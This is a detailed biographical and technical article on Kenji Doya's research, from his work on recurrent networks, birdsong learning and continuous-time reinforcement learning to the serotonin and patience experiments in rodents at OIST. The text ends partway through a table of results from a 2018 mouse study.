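# Kenji Doya: from the University of Tokyo to neural computation at OIST

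## How did Doya train, from Tokyo to San Diego?

Kenji Doya is a Japanese engineer and computational neuroscientist who builds mathematical models of what the brain's circuits compute. Since 2004 he has led the Neural Computation Unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), in the far south of Japan, where his group studies how animals and machines learn from reward. He writes on his OIST profile page, *Kenji Doya*, that understanding how people learn skills and make decisions "means I can build machines that can do the same or more". His first research project was also about reward, but he spent most of the next ten years studying how a network of neurons can store and replay a rhythmic movement.

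### Networks, errors and rewards

In this field, a neural network is a set of simple model neurons ("units") joined by connections of adjustable strength ("weights"). In a feed-forward network, signals run one way, from input to output, and the same input always produces the same output. A recurrent neural network also has feedback connections, so its activity can continue and change over time even when the input stays constant. Modeling walking or singing requires a network like this.

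Back-propagation is a way to set a neural network's weights when the right output is known. The algorithm compares the network's output with the right one, works backward through the connections to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions and receives a reward, a number for how well things went, but is never shown the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Learning*, a set of lecture slides (Doya, 2019), defines reinforcement learning as learning a policy, a rule that leads from the current state to an action, so as to maximize rewards. Since rewards often come late, the learner also needs a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count now. A reward of size r that is k steps away counts as γᵏ ×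 r. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, now. At 0.5, it is worth about 0.001, so the learner would give up almost nothing now to get it.

### A walking robot and a post in Tokyo

Doya earned his bachelor's degree in March 1984 and his master's in March 1986, both in mathematical engineering at the University of Tokyo. For his undergraduate project he built a robot that learned to walk. According to OIST's *How the serotonin system connects robots with mental health*, the robot explored movements at random and used reward as feedback, which is the principle of reinforcement learning. In *Neural Circuit for Mental Simulation*, Doya (2017) adds that the robot searched over cycles of four postures and learned from its performance, and he credits the work to "Doya & Nakano, 1985". Nakano is presumably Kaoru Nakano, a professor he thanks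 in his doctoral thesis.

In April 1986 he became a research associate in the same department. *Kenji Doya*, a page from ATR, the institute near Kyoto where he later worked, lists the laboratories of Jin-ichi Nagumo, Shuji Yoshizawa, S. Arimoto and Shun-ichi Amari for this post. Yoshizawa supervised him for seven years and coauthored nearly everything he published about networks in that period.

### The thesis

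Doya (1991), in *A Study of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked where a practiced movement is stored, such as a guitarist's fingering of chords once it no longer needs conscious attention. Nobody had found in an animal anything like the table of joint angles that an industrial robot replays, one row per time step. Physiologists had found central pattern generators in leeches, lobsters, lampreys and cats. These are circuits that produce the rhythm of locomotion on their own, but they are inherited and their patterns are fixed. Doya supposed that a learned movement might be stored in the weights of a recurrent network, whose activity would then trace out the movement. The problem was then to find weights that make a network oscillate with a given waveform.

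He and Yoshizawa had published a first solution in the journal *Neural Networks* in 1989, under the name "adaptive neural oscillator", and the thesis builds on it. Each unit i obeys

τᵢ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ + bᵢ,  with yᵢ = g(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the unit's internal state, yᵢ its output, wᵢⱼ the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i, and bᵢ a constant bias. The term −xᵢ makes the state leak over a time τᵢ, so a unit works as a running average of its recent input. The function g limits the result to between −1 and 1. Most learning networks of the time updated in discrete steps. Doya wanted continuous time because real neurons do not update in unison, and because units that integrate and leak can tolerate small timing disturbances in their inputs.

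The network has one output unit and several hidden units, and it runs in two modes. In the memorizing mode, the experimenter feeds the desired waveform d(t) into the hidden units, which makes them oscillate with the same period as d(t) but with various shapes and phases. The output unit adds these oscillations up, and learning adjusts the weights until the sum resembles d(t). In the regenerating mode, the experimenter replaces d(t) with the network's own output. If the output equals d(t), the hidden units receive the same input as before, and the oscillation continues by itself.

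The learning rule has to cope with the fact that a unit's output depends on the whole recent history of its inputs. Doya therefore took derivatives of functions of time (Fréchet derivatives) where ordinary back-propagation takes derivatives of numbers. Write z for the activity of the output unit, vᵢ for the weight from hidden unit i to it, and F[·] for the leaky averaging that a unit performs. The error to reduce is ½(z − d)², and the weights into the output unit change as

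dvᵢ/dt = −ε₁ (z − d) · (1 − z²)/2 · F[yᵢ].

The factors are the current error, the slope of the output unit's squashing function (how far its output moves when its state moves), and the smoothed recent activity of the hidden unit. If the output is too high and hidden unit i has lately been active, vᵢ goes down. For a weight into hidden unit i, the rule carries the error one layer further back:

dwᵢⱼ/dt = −ε₂ (z − d) · (1 − z²)/2 · F[ vᵢ · (1 − yᵢ²)/2 · F[yⱼ] ].

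The averaging appears twice because a signal from unit j passes through two leaky units before it reaches the output. The parameters ε₁ and ε₂ set the speed of learning.

The rule isn't strictly gradient descent, as Doya acknowledges, because it ignores the indirect influence a hidden unit has on the output through other hidden units. In a later chapter he derived a full version that includes this influence, but it takes much more computation. For a network with one output unit and six hidden ones, leaving input units aside, his formulas give roughly 2,400 operations per time step, compared with 42 for the simpler rule, before constant factors. He ran both versions from five random starting points on each of three tasks. The simpler rule did better on a pair of sine waves, while the full version did better on a complex waveform and a chaotic signal. He concluded that the full version is worth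 the extra computation only for a small network that must learn a complicated pattern.

### What the simulations produced, and where learning failed

In one run, a network with four hidden units could not sustain the oscillation on its own after 50 units of time in the memorizing mode (one unit is a neuron's decay time). It could after 100, and after 150 its period was closer to the target. Training the hidden weights mattered for harder patterns. A network that trained only its output weights learned a sine wave of period 4 but failed on one of period 2 and on a complex waveform. It regenerated both when it trained its hidden weights too. Networks whose units had a decay time of 1 could learn periods from 1 to about 20, though they made very short periods somewhat too long and very long ones too short.

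Some of the results went beyond single rhythms:

- A steady input could set the tempo. Doya trained a network on periods of 2, 3 and 4 at three input levels, and the period then varied continuously with the level.
- One network of 21 units held two separate rhythms and one of 51 held three, with the starting state selecting which would play.
- A network trained on the sequences 1-2-3 and 1-3-2 could continue either from a fragment. Given "2 1", it went on 3, 2, 1, 3, 2.
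- Four units, trained for 50,000 units of time on one of the three variables of a chaotic system (Rössler's equations), produced chaotic activity of their own. Its shape differed from the original's but kept the characteristic folding.

Doya also reported failures. With complex waveforms, the learning often got stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though a much better set exists. Sometimes the network matched the target almost perfectly in the memorizing mode, then drifted off once it ran alone. While d(t) drives the hidden units, it keeps correcting them. Without it, any deviation in the output feeds back into the network and may grow. Doya proposed gradually mixing the network's own output into the teaching signal, or adding noise to that signal, so that unstable solutions would produce errors during training.

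The most serious problem was bifurcations, points at which a tiny change in the weights changes the kind of activity a network produces. Gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights having small effects. But an untrained network with small weights settles to rest, and to become an oscillator it has to cross a bifurcation where the resting state becomes unstable. At some bifurcations the network's activity jumps, and Doya saw the error rise abruptly in several of his runs. In the worst case, he wrote, learning never converges. He called this "a fundamental problem of supervised learning in recurrent neural networks" and published a conference paper on it the following year. He also thought it improbable that real brains use back-propagation.

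### A wheel with no legs

The last part of Doya's thesis connects the oscillator to a body. A rhythm is useful for locomotion only if it fits the legs and the ground. He and Yoshizawa reworked this part into a 1991 conference paper, *Adaptive Synchronization of Neural and Physical Oscillators*. They used the simplest body they could think of, a "zero-legged" wheel with a weight that slides back and forth on a track inside it. The wheel rolls only if the weight moves at the right phase of the rotation. Without sensory feedback, the wheel wandered left and right.

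Their rule looks for a combination of the sensory signals (the wheel's angle and speed, the weight's position and velocity) that matches the activity of the network's units, and then feeds that combination back into the network to hold the two in step. There are many ways of being in step, however, and most of them get the wheel nowhere. So Doya and Yoshizawa let performance control the speed of learning:

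η(t) = η₀ { z(t) − z̄(t) }

where z is now the smoothed speed of rotation and z̄ its recent average. When the wheel rolls faster than it has lately been rolling, the current phase relation gets reinforced; when it rolls more slowly, η turns negative and the rule weakens it. After 40 runs of ten seconds each, the wheel in their example rolled steadily in the desired direction. Training with wheels from 2 to 10 centimeters in radius led to different feedback weights for each size.

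The system here learns from a score alone, without a teacher to supply the right movement, and Doya evidently came to see this as reinforcement learning. ATR's *Kenji Doya's Publications by Research Topics* lists the wheel paper under that heading, next to a 1990 article on the walking robot. He had already pointed out a weakness of the method in his thesis: it relies on the "optimistic assumption" that the system will at some point stumble on a fairly good movement, which it can then stabilize.

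### When he became a doctor

The University of Tokyo granted Doya a Doctor of Engineering on 18 September 1991, according to its repository's record for Doya (1991), *連続時間神経回路網における学習アルゴリズムの研究*, his thesis under its Japanese title. The thesis is dated 31 May 1991, and both ATR and OIST give 1991 as the year of the degree. A 2022 CV on OIST's site and a CV hosted by the International Neural Network Society (INNS, 2023) mistakenly give 1994. The two CVs agree almost line for line, so the later one probably repeats the error from the earlier one.

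### Lobster neurons at San Diego

Doya had already left for California when he received his degree. From July 1991 to September 1993 he was a postdoctoral researcher with Allen Selverston, a biologist at the University of California, San Diego, who studied the circuits that generate rhythms in invertebrates. Selverston's best-known preparation was the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives the animal's stomach. Selverston and Peter Rowat had already tried continuous-time back-propagation on models of the ganglion, so there was a ready use for Doya's methods.

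That use was fitting models of single neurons. The standard model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, describes a neuron's voltage as the result of several ionic currents through its membrane, each with gates that open and close as the voltage changes. By the 1990s such models could have hundreds of parameters, which modelers often tuned by hand. In *A Hodgkin-Huxley Type Neuron Model That Learns Slow Non-Spike Oscillation*, Doya, Selverston and Rowat noticed that the equations amount to a small recurrent network of squashing functions, multipliers and leaky integrators, and so could be trained as a network. In effect they kept the memorizing mode, since during training the target neuron's recorded voltage drives the gates instead of the model's own.

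Doya and his colleagues first tried to recover the 12 known parameters of a simulated neuron from its voltage traces. In 83 of 100 trials the error fell below 1.3 millivolts. The fitted parameters averaged close to the true values, which they took as a sign that the method had found them. That evidence is weakened by the random starting values, which were already centered on the true ones. The spread of the fitted values is more informative. The voltage at which sodium gates open was tightly clustered, while the maximum strengths of the currents stayed almost as scattered as they had started. Many different neurons can therefore produce nearly the same trace, and the team did present it as an advantage that their method maps a region of good solutions, where hand-tuning finds a single point.

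Then they turned to a real cell, the lobster's DG neuron. Under certain drugs, its voltage swings slowly between about −70 and −50 millivolts, once every 5 to 20 seconds, without the cell firing. After 700 cycles of training, a model with three currents followed the recording closely. An oscillating neuron needs a fast process that amplifies changes in voltage and a slower one that opposes them. In the classic model, an inward sodium current amplifies the changes and an outward potassium current opposes them. In the fitted DG model, the shutting-off of an outward potassium current, the A-current, amplified the changes and a slow inward current opposed them. The team had chosen these currents based on recordings from other neurons, so this mechanism was a hypothesis for experimenters to check. Doya and Selverston also published a paper in 1994 on using artificial neural networks to reduce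 neuron models to fewer variables.

### Birdsong at the Salk Institute

In October 1993 Doya moved to Terrence Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute, also in San Diego, for a year. They studied how the zebra finch learns to sing. A young male first memorizes the song of a tutor, usually his father, and then practices until his own song matches the memory. In some songbird species, the two phases can be months apart.

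Back-propagation is of little help with the second phase. The bird can hear that a syllable came out wrong, but he can't tell from the sound which muscle he should have tensed. Listening gives him only a score, so Doya faced the same problem as with his walking robot.

In *A Novel Reinforcement Model of Birdsong Vocalization Learning*, Doya and Sejnowski matched the parts of a trial-and-error learner to the songbird's anatomy. A direct pathway produces the song: an area called HVc sets the order of the syllables, and a second area, RA, turns each syllable into commands for the vocal organ. A side loop runs through two other areas, LMAN and area X. Adults with damage to this loop still sing normally, but young birds don't learn properly. Their song becomes fixed too early if LMAN is damaged and never settles if area X is damaged. Doya and Sejnowski proposed that LMAN varies the song by making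 small random changes to the connections from HVc to RA, and that area X evaluates the result. Area X receives dopamine or a related chemical from the midbrain, and in many species these chemicals signal reward or attention. Biologists still use the zebra finch to study trial-and-error learning, including at a Columbia University laboratory that Chavarro (2025) describes in *From Birdsong to Breakthroughs*.

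Their model had five HVc units, one per syllable, and 16 RA units that drove a simple synthesizer with four controls: breath, throttling of the airway, and membrane tension in two directions. On every trial the program changed the weights W by an amount ΔW, the sum of a running guess G about which direction is good and some random noise. It then sang the syllable and computed a score r from the match between its spectrogram and the tutor's. If r beat the recent average, the change stayed. Either way the guess was revised:

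G ← α · (r − average of r) / (standard deviation of r) · ΔW + (1 − α) · G.

A change that scored unusually well pulls G toward itself, and one that scored badly pushes G away.

After 200 to 300 trials, the model's match with a recorded finch song reached 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. Doya and Sejnowski conceded that the fine structure of the syllables was still wrong, and suspected the crude synthesizer. To check, they used the model's song as the tutor for a fresh copy of the model, which has the same "voice", and the match rose to 0.96. That supports their suspicion, but the 0.96 measures how well one model imitates another, so it adds no evidence about real finches. I find a different test most telling for their theory of area X.

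With G fixed at zero, the model varied its song at random without building up a preferred direction of change, and its learning was "hopelessly slow", much like that of young birds without area X.

In their model, Doya and Sejnowski assumed that HVc already had its syllables in order and that area X could already compare sounds with the memory of the tutor. They also scored each syllable separately. With a single score at the end of the song, the learner would have the much harder problem of working out which syllable was responsible for it. But real finches need tens of thousands of attempts, so a more realistic model could have learned more slowly and still stayed within that number.

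Doya had moved to ATR by the time the paper appeared in 1995. From 1996 he published on reinforcement learning in continuous time, which combined the use of reward in the walking robot with the mathematics of his thesis.

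## What did he do at ATR in Kyoto?

Doya joined ATR, the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International in Seika, Kyoto Prefecture, as a senior researcher in October 1994. According to ATR, he led the computational neurobiology group of the Dynamic Brain Project from October 1996 to September 1999. The Japan Science and Technology Corporation (JST) ran the project, and its head was Mitsuo Kawato, who worked on theories of the cerebellum. In October 1999 Doya became director of his own JST project, "Metalearning, neuromodulation and emotion", which lasted until 2005. OIST also lists him as a department head at ATR's Computational Neuroscience Laboratories from 2003 to 2011, so for seven of those years he had posts in both Kyoto and Okinawa.

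He was a visiting associate professor at the nearby Nara Institute of Science and Technology from 1995 to 2006, and a visiting professor there until 2015. One of the doctoral students he supervised at Nara, Jun Morimoto, worked with him on a robot that learned to stand up.

### Reinforcement learning without time steps

Most reinforcement learning algorithms of the 1990s worked in turns, with the learner seeing a state and picking one of a few actions each time. To use such an algorithm on a robot, an engineer first had to divide time, positions and forces into discrete steps. Doya (2000) explained in *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space* that coarse steps make the robot move jerkily, while fine ones create so many states and time steps that learning takes a huge amount of memory and a huge number of trials. A clever partition can avoid both problems, but only if the engineer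 already knows a good deal about the task.

Doya's alternative, which he had first published in *Temporal Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (1995), starts from the value V(t), the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting less:

V(t) = ∫ e^(−(s−t)/τ) · r(s) ds,  for s from t to infinity.

Here r(s) is the reward at time s, and the time constant τ replaces the discount factor. A reward τ seconds away counts about 37% as much as one now. For an algorithm with time steps of length Δt, the matching discount factor is about 1 − Δt/τ.

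Differentiating this definition gives dV/dt = V/τ − r, which holds at every moment if the learner's predictions are right. The amount by which it fails to hold is the temporal-difference error:

δ(t) = r(t) − V(t)/τ + dV/dt

where r(t) is the reward at this moment, V(t) is the learner's current estimate of the value, and dV/dt is the speed at which that estimate is rising. Suppose a single reward lies ahead. As it comes closer, V should rise at the rate V/τ, so the last two terms cancel and δ is zero. If V rises faster than that, δ is positive, and things are going better than the learner predicted.

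The learner has two parts, and both use δ. The "critic" corrects its estimate of V, with larger corrections for states the system passed through more recently. The "actor" chooses the force to apply and adds random noise to it. When δ is positive, the actor shifts its future choices in the direction of the noise, much as the birdsong model kept the random changes that scored well. Doya also derived a faster method for a learner that has a model of how its forces affect its motion. This method finds the direction in which V rises most steeply and uses the model to convert that direction into a force.

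He tested the methods on a simulated pendulum that has to swing itself upright and stay there. Gravity can pull on it with a torque of 9.8 units while its motor produces at most 5, so it can't push itself straight up. It has to swing back and forth to gain momentum, then brake before it falls down the other side. The reward was the height of the tip. A 20-second trial was a success if the pendulum spent more than 10 seconds within 45 degrees of upright, and Doya counted the trials before the tenth success. A standard actor-critic algorithm that divided the states into boxes needed about five times as many trials as the continuous version, and the method with a model learned several times faster than the continuous version.

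Doya attributed the difference to how the two algorithms represented space. Both ran with the same time step of 0.02 seconds, so continuous time probably doesn't explain it. His critic and actor were built from smooth, overlapping functions, so what they learned at one position carried over to nearby positions. A 15 × 15 grid of these functions was enough, while the standard algorithm failed with 25 × 25 boxes and needed 30 × 30. The standard algorithm could also push only at full force in one direction or the other, which probably hurt its performance.

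Learning was harder when the pendulum got a reward of 1 for being upright and 0 otherwise than when it got 0 for being upright and −1 otherwise, although the two schemes differ only by a constant. This happened because V started at zero everywhere. With penalties, the states the learner had visited soon had lower values than those it had not, which led it to explore.

Doya had no proof that the whole process would reach a good solution. Without a penalty for over-rotation, the learner sometimes ended up spinning the pendulum forever. The grid of functions also grows quickly with the number of variables. The pendulum has two variables and needed 225 functions, while a cart balancing a pole has four and needed 11,025. The most lasting result for robotics was probably that having a model helps. Morimoto later cited this advantage as a reason for using model-based learning to teach a biped to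 walk.

### A robot that learned to stand up

Morimoto and Doya (2001), in *Acquisition of stand-up behavior by a real robot using hierarchical reinforcement learning*, studied a robot whose state had six variables, three angles and their speeds. The robot was a chain of three rigid links, 70 centimeters long and just under 5 kilograms, with motors at the hip and knee but none where it touched the ground. Because of its shape, it couldn't get up slowly through a series of balanced postures, so it had to throw its weight and use the momentum.

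They split the learning into two levels. The upper level uses only posture, not speed, on a coarse grid with steps of 25 to 50 degrees, and its action is to choose the next posture to aim for. It gets a reward if the robot stands up and a smaller one for each intermediate posture the robot reaches. The smaller reward increases with the height of the head. The lower level uses Doya's continuous actor-critic to find the torques that move the body from one posture to the next. A simple spring-like controller already pulls the joints toward the target, and the actor learns what to add.

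In simulation, the robot learned to stand up in 7 of 10 runs, after an average of 749 trials. Morimoto and Doya then loaded what it had learned in those seven runs into the real robot, which continued learning. The real robot succeeded in 6 of 7 runs, after an average of 164 more trials. These averages cover only successful runs, and learning counted as complete at the tenth successful stand-up.

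To find out whether the two levels were worth having, they simulated a simpler robot with one working joint:

| Method | Successful runs out of 10 | Average trials in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, hip steps of 25 degrees | 9 | 408 |
| Two levels, hip steps of 30 degrees | 10 | 375 |
| Two levels, hip steps of 50 degrees | 2 | 463 |
| One level, with a hand-crafted reward | 5 | 1,685 |

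The two-level method clearly performed better, provided someone picked a suitable step size. With 50-degree steps, the grid skipped a posture the robot needed to pass through. Without the reward for intermediate postures, the robot never learned to stand in ten runs of 1,000 trials. Morimoto and Doya chose the upper level's variables, steps and rewards by hand, and left it to future work to have the robot find the variables and step sizes itself.

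### Three regions, three kinds of learning

While working on these algorithms, Doya also asked where the brain might run them. Textbooks had long described the cerebellum and the basal ganglia as controlling movement, but by the late 1990s researchers were finding both active in tasks without movement. In *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?*, Doya (1999) suggested that the regions differ in how they learn, whatever the learning is for. He proposed that the cerebellum specializes in supervised learning, where a teaching signal gives the error in each output. The basal ganglia would specialize in reinforcement learning, where the signal is a single number for reward, and the cerebral cortex in unsupervised learning, which finds regularities in the input without a teaching signal.

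The evidence was strongest for the cerebellum. Each of its main output cells, the Purkinje cells, receives input from about 200,000 parallel fibers but only one climbing fiber. Recordings showed that climbing fibers carry movement errors, such as the slip of an image across the retina. When both kinds of input are active together, the parallel-fiber connection weakens. This arrangement is roughly suited to supervised learning, as David Marr and James Albus had suggested around 1970.

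For the basal ganglia, Doya could draw on Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. These neurons fire when a reward comes unexpectedly or when a cue predicts one, and δ rises at the same moments. They send their output to the striatum, the input stage of the basal ganglia, where dopamine affects whether connections strengthen or weaken. The evidence for the cortex was less specific. Neurons there become tuned to features of what an animal sees, and their connections strengthen when input and response coincide, which fits many models of unsupervised learning.

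Most of these ideas already existed. Doya added the proposal that the regions differ mainly in the kind of learning they do, and he worked out how they could work together. In one of his schemes, the cortex represents the current situation and a possible action, the cerebellum predicts what the action would lead to, and the basal ganglia evaluate the predicted result. The brain can then reject a bad action without trying it. Once a skill is well practiced, the cerebellum could store it as a direct link from situation to action, freeing the rest of the network. Doya checked the schemes against nine published brain-imaging studies of people learning sequences of movements. The basal ganglia were active in four of the five studies where people learned without noticing, and the prefrontal cortex was active in three of the four where they searched for the right order. This fits his account, but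 he was interpreting existing results.

The main objection concerns how separate the regions are. Doya wrote that there are "no direct anatomical connections" between the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, and proposed that they communicate through the cortex. *The basal ganglia and the cerebellum* (Bostan and Strick, 2018) reviewed evidence that the two are also linked below the cortex. Two regions can exchange signals and still learn differently, but reward signals found inside the cerebellum are harder to reconcile with the proposal. Some climbing fibers respond to unexpected rewards and, after training, to the cues that predict them, much like dopamine neurons. However, they often fire more both when results are worse than expected and when they are better, and researchers still disagree on whether damage to the cerebellum impairs reinforcement learning in people.

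The three-way division now looks too neat, though it remains a common starting point. Caligiore, Miall and colleagues (2019), for instance, set out in *The super-learning hypothesis* to integrate the learning processes of the three regions. In a Japanese text from 2003, Doya called the division a very important clue to the design of brain circuits, but added that the brain probably uses principles of computation that nobody has noticed yet.

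### Action values in the striatum

If the basal ganglia do reinforcement learning, some of their neurons should represent how much reward each action is likely to bring. Samejima, Doya and colleagues looked for such neurons in monkeys. OIST lists their 2005 paper, *Representation of action-specific reward values in the striatum*, among Doya's representative publications.

The monkeys turned a handle left or right, and each direction had a 10, 50 or 90% chance of bringing a large reward. The chances changed from one block of trials to the next, which allowed the team to separate an action's value from the choice. A monkey should choose left when left is at 90% and right is at 50%, and also when left is at 50% and right is at 10%, but left is worth less in the second case. A neuron that encodes the value of turning left will fire differently in the two blocks, unlike one that encodes only the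 choice. In the delay before the monkey moved, more than a third of the striatal projection neurons fired according to the value of one of the two actions. Fewer fired according to the choice or the difference between the values.

This was good evidence for the basal ganglia part of the proposal, although recordings alone can't show that the monkeys used these signals to choose. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein pointed out in 2018 that neural activity and action values both drift slowly, so they can correlate by accident. Using standard analyses, they found apparent action-value neurons even in recordings from animals doing something unrelated. The behavior may not be pure reinforcement learning either. Makoto Ito and Doya (2015), in a study described in OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, found that a model with a few discrete internal states, each with its own policy, fitted rats' choices between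 two options better than reinforcement learning models did.

### Four chemicals, four quantities

The stand-up robot had depended on many numbers that Morimoto and Doya set by hand: learning rates, discount factors, and a schedule for reducing the noise between the 300th and the 600th trial. According to ATR's description of the metalearning project, most learning robots worked only in laboratories because they needed this kind of tuning. Even very primitive animals adapt to unfamiliar surroundings without an engineer's help. Doya concluded that the brain must somehow regulate its own learning, which he called metalearning.

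His candidates were the neuromodulators. Small groups of cells deep in the brain produce these chemicals and send them almost everywhere, which is what one would expect of a signal that sets a global parameter. In the 1999 paper he tentatively tied serotonin to the cost of acting. By 2002, in *Metalearning and neuromodulation*, he had moved it to the discount factor and had a complete scheme:

| Neuromodulator | Quantity | Role in the algorithm |
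|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Temporal-difference error, δ | Corrects predictions and choices |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Sets how far ahead the learner looks |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Sets how strictly the learner picks the best-looking action |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | Sets how fast new experience replaces old |

The inverse temperature β comes from a common rule for choosing actions, in which the probability of an action with value Q is proportional to e^(βQ). If two actions are worth 1 and 0, a learner picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99% of the time when β = 5, so it explores less as β rises.

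Each quantity involves a trade-off. At a learning rate of 0.1, the learner averages over roughly its last ten experiences; a higher rate makes it adapt faster but also forget faster. For a goal n steps away, OIST's chapter suggests a discount factor of about 1 − 1/n. A much lower factor makes the learner impulsive, while one very close to 1 makes the predictions harder to learn because the values become so large that their fluctuations obscure the reward just received.

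In *Prediction of immediate and future rewards differentially recruits cortico-basal ganglia loops*, Tanaka, Doya and colleagues (2004) tested the part about time by scanning people's brains as they pressed one of two buttons in response to a figure on a screen. Their choice determined how much money they won or lost and which figure came next. In one condition, the best policy was to take a gain of about 20 yen at every step. In the other, the best policy was to accept two losses of about 20 yen to reach a gain of about 100, while taking the small gains led to a loss of about 100.

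When people learned from immediate rewards, the striatum and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex were active. When they had to work toward the later reward, several more areas were also active, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the cerebellum and the dorsal raphe nucleus, a major source of the brain's serotonin. Tanaka and her colleagues then calculated what a learner would have predicted at each step under six discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and looked for brain activity that correlated with each prediction. They found a gradient in the striatum, from activity toward the lower front that matched the short-sighted predictions to activity toward the upper back that matched the far-sighted ones.

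The raphe activity is what the serotonin hypothesis predicts, but a scanner measures blood flow and can't show which cells caused the change. The second condition was also harder, which could explain some of the additional activity. The gradient suggests that several loops may make predictions over different time spans, rather than sharing a single discount factor. Serotonin might shift the balance between them.

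The dopamine pairing has held up best of the four, and it was the least new. The evidence on noradrenaline is mixed. Short bursts seem to favor the best response, as a high β would, while steady activity seems to promote exploration. Acetylcholine does help animals learn from new sensory input, but Yu and Dayan proposed in 2005 that it signals expected uncertainty and that noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, which divides their roles differently than Doya did.

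Serotonin's role has proved the most contentious. In another theory, published in the same 2002 volume of *Neural Networks*, serotonin opposes dopamine. Experiments on rodents, many of them by Doya's group in Okinawa, have since linked serotonin neurons to waiting for delayed rewards, but other laboratories have linked the same neurons to switching choices when the rules change. Grossman and colleagues suggested in 2021 that serotonin helps to adjust the learning rate, a role Doya had assigned to acetylcholine. By then Doya had broadened his own view, conjecturing with two colleagues that serotonin originally evolved to signal how much time and resources an animal has for acting, learning and developing.

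## What has he built at OIST, and what does he do there now?

Doya started work in Okinawa in 2004 with the first group of researchers on projects meant to prepare the way for OIST, according to the institute's *Prof. Kenji Doya receives 9th Tateishi Special Prize* (2026). He was the principal investigator of the Neural Computation Unit. When OIST became a graduate university in 2011, he became a professor and his unit could take OIST's own doctoral students. His OIST profile lists him as vice provost for research until 2014.

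The unit aims to develop robust, flexible learning algorithms and to find out how brains learn that way. OIST describes the unit's approach as a mix of "top-down" theory and "bottom-up" experiment. Some members write algorithms and try them on robots or in simulations, while others record from rats and mice or analyze brain scans of people with depression. A learning algorithm contains quantities, such as a discount factor, that an experimenter can look for in an animal. If the animal behaves in a way the algorithm can't explain, the theorists have to change the theory. Both happened in the unit's longest-running research, on serotonin.

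### The robot that stayed put

At ATR, Morimoto and Doya had written the stand-up robot's rewards by hand. Animals get their reward functions from evolution, so Doya's group built robots that had to "survive" by finding battery packs and "reproduce" by exchanging artificial genes over infrared. The group wanted to see whether such robots could find their own reward functions, and OIST reports that they did. In 2014, Stefan Elfwing and Doya described how different mating strategies emerged within a robot colony.

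The researchers set one robot to value only the near future, and it did not move even when a battery pack was in sight. It set off only when they put the pack very close. To Doya, it "looked like being in a depressed state".

A small penalty for moving is enough to produce this behavior. Suppose a battery gives a reward of 1 and each step subtracts 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, fetching the battery is worthwhile from up to ten steps away. With a factor of 0.5, it is worthwhile only from up to three steps away, and beyond that the best policy is to sit still.

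Doya published the idea that serotonin controls how far ahead the brain looks in his 2002 metalearning paper, two years before the unit existed. OIST presents the robot as the origin of this idea, but unless the robot dates from his years at ATR, it probably illustrated a hypothesis he already had.

### Rats that wait

If serotonin makes animals give more weight to future rewards, it should be high while an animal waits for one. In *Activation of the central serotonergic system in response to delayed but not omitted rewards* (2011), Kayoko Miyazaki and Katsuhiko Miyazaki, two researchers in the unit, tested this with Doya on rats that went back and forth between a food site and a water site. They sampled fluid in the dorsal raphe nucleus, the serotonin source that had been active in Tanaka's brain scans. Serotonin was higher when the rats had to wait up to four seconds for the reward than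 when it came at once. Dopamine did not change significantly.

Fluid sampling is too slow to track changes during a single wait, so the team also recorded from individual neurons. OIST's *Neural Computation Unit researchers find a new role of serotonin in regulation of patience* (2011) reports that serotonin neurons fired faster while rats waited and, if the delay grew longer, kept firing until the reward came. When rats gave up, the firing dropped before they left.

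A comparison within the task suggests that the neurons were not merely responding to the rat's posture. Rats had to hold their noses in a hole both when waiting for the reward and when waiting for a tone that announced it, but the neurons fired significantly less during the wait for the tone, according to *The Role of Serotonin in the Regulation of Patience and Impulsivity*, a 2012 review by the same team. The team identified serotonin neurons by their broad spikes, slow firing and response to a drug, but other cells can also meet those criteria.

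The recordings could not show whether the firing kept the rats waiting or only accompanied the waiting. In 2012 the team suppressed the neurons with drugs, and the rats became worse at waiting. The team's next step was to activate the neurons.

### Mice under blue light

To do this, the Miyazakis and Doya used optogenetics, which controls neurons with light. They used mice genetically modified to have a light-sensitive channel only in their serotonin neurons, and implanted an optical fiber above the dorsal raphe to deliver blue light, which activates those neurons.

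OIST's *Fed Up with Waiting?* (2014) describes the first experiment, in which five mice held their noses in a hole for food that came after 3, 6 or 9 seconds or, in a quarter of the trials, never came. The trials without food measured how long the mice were willing to wait, which averaged 12.0 seconds without stimulation and 17.5 seconds with it. That is an increase of 46%, although the team's next paper puts the effect in this experiment at about 30%. Stimulation also made the mice give up less often when the food took 9 seconds to come.

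Another laboratory soon obtained the same effect. Fonseca, Murakami and Mainen (2015), in *Activation of Dorsal Raphe Serotonergic Neurons Promotes Waiting but Is Not Reinforcing*, found that mice neither sought nor avoided the stimulation, so it is unlikely that they stayed at the hole because the light felt good.

Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues then asked when stimulation works, in *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin* (2018). They used seven mice with the light-sensitive channel and five ordinary mice as controls. Each mouse waited 0.3 seconds at one hole for a tone, then went to a second hole to wait for food. At the start of the second wait, it received 0.8 seconds of either blue light or yellow light, which does not activate the neurons. The experimenters varied the chance of food, the number of pellets and the delay. The table gives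 average waiting times in trials where no food came.

| Chance of food | Pellets | Delay when food came | Wait without stimulation | Wait with stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 3 s | 6.95 s | 7.89 s |
| 50% | 1 | 3 s | 6.04 s | 6.19 s |
| 25% | 1 | 3 s | 5.69 s | 5.67 s |
| 25% | 3 | 3 s | 6.20 s | 6.19 s |
| 75% | 1 | 6 s | 11.00 s | 12.23 s |
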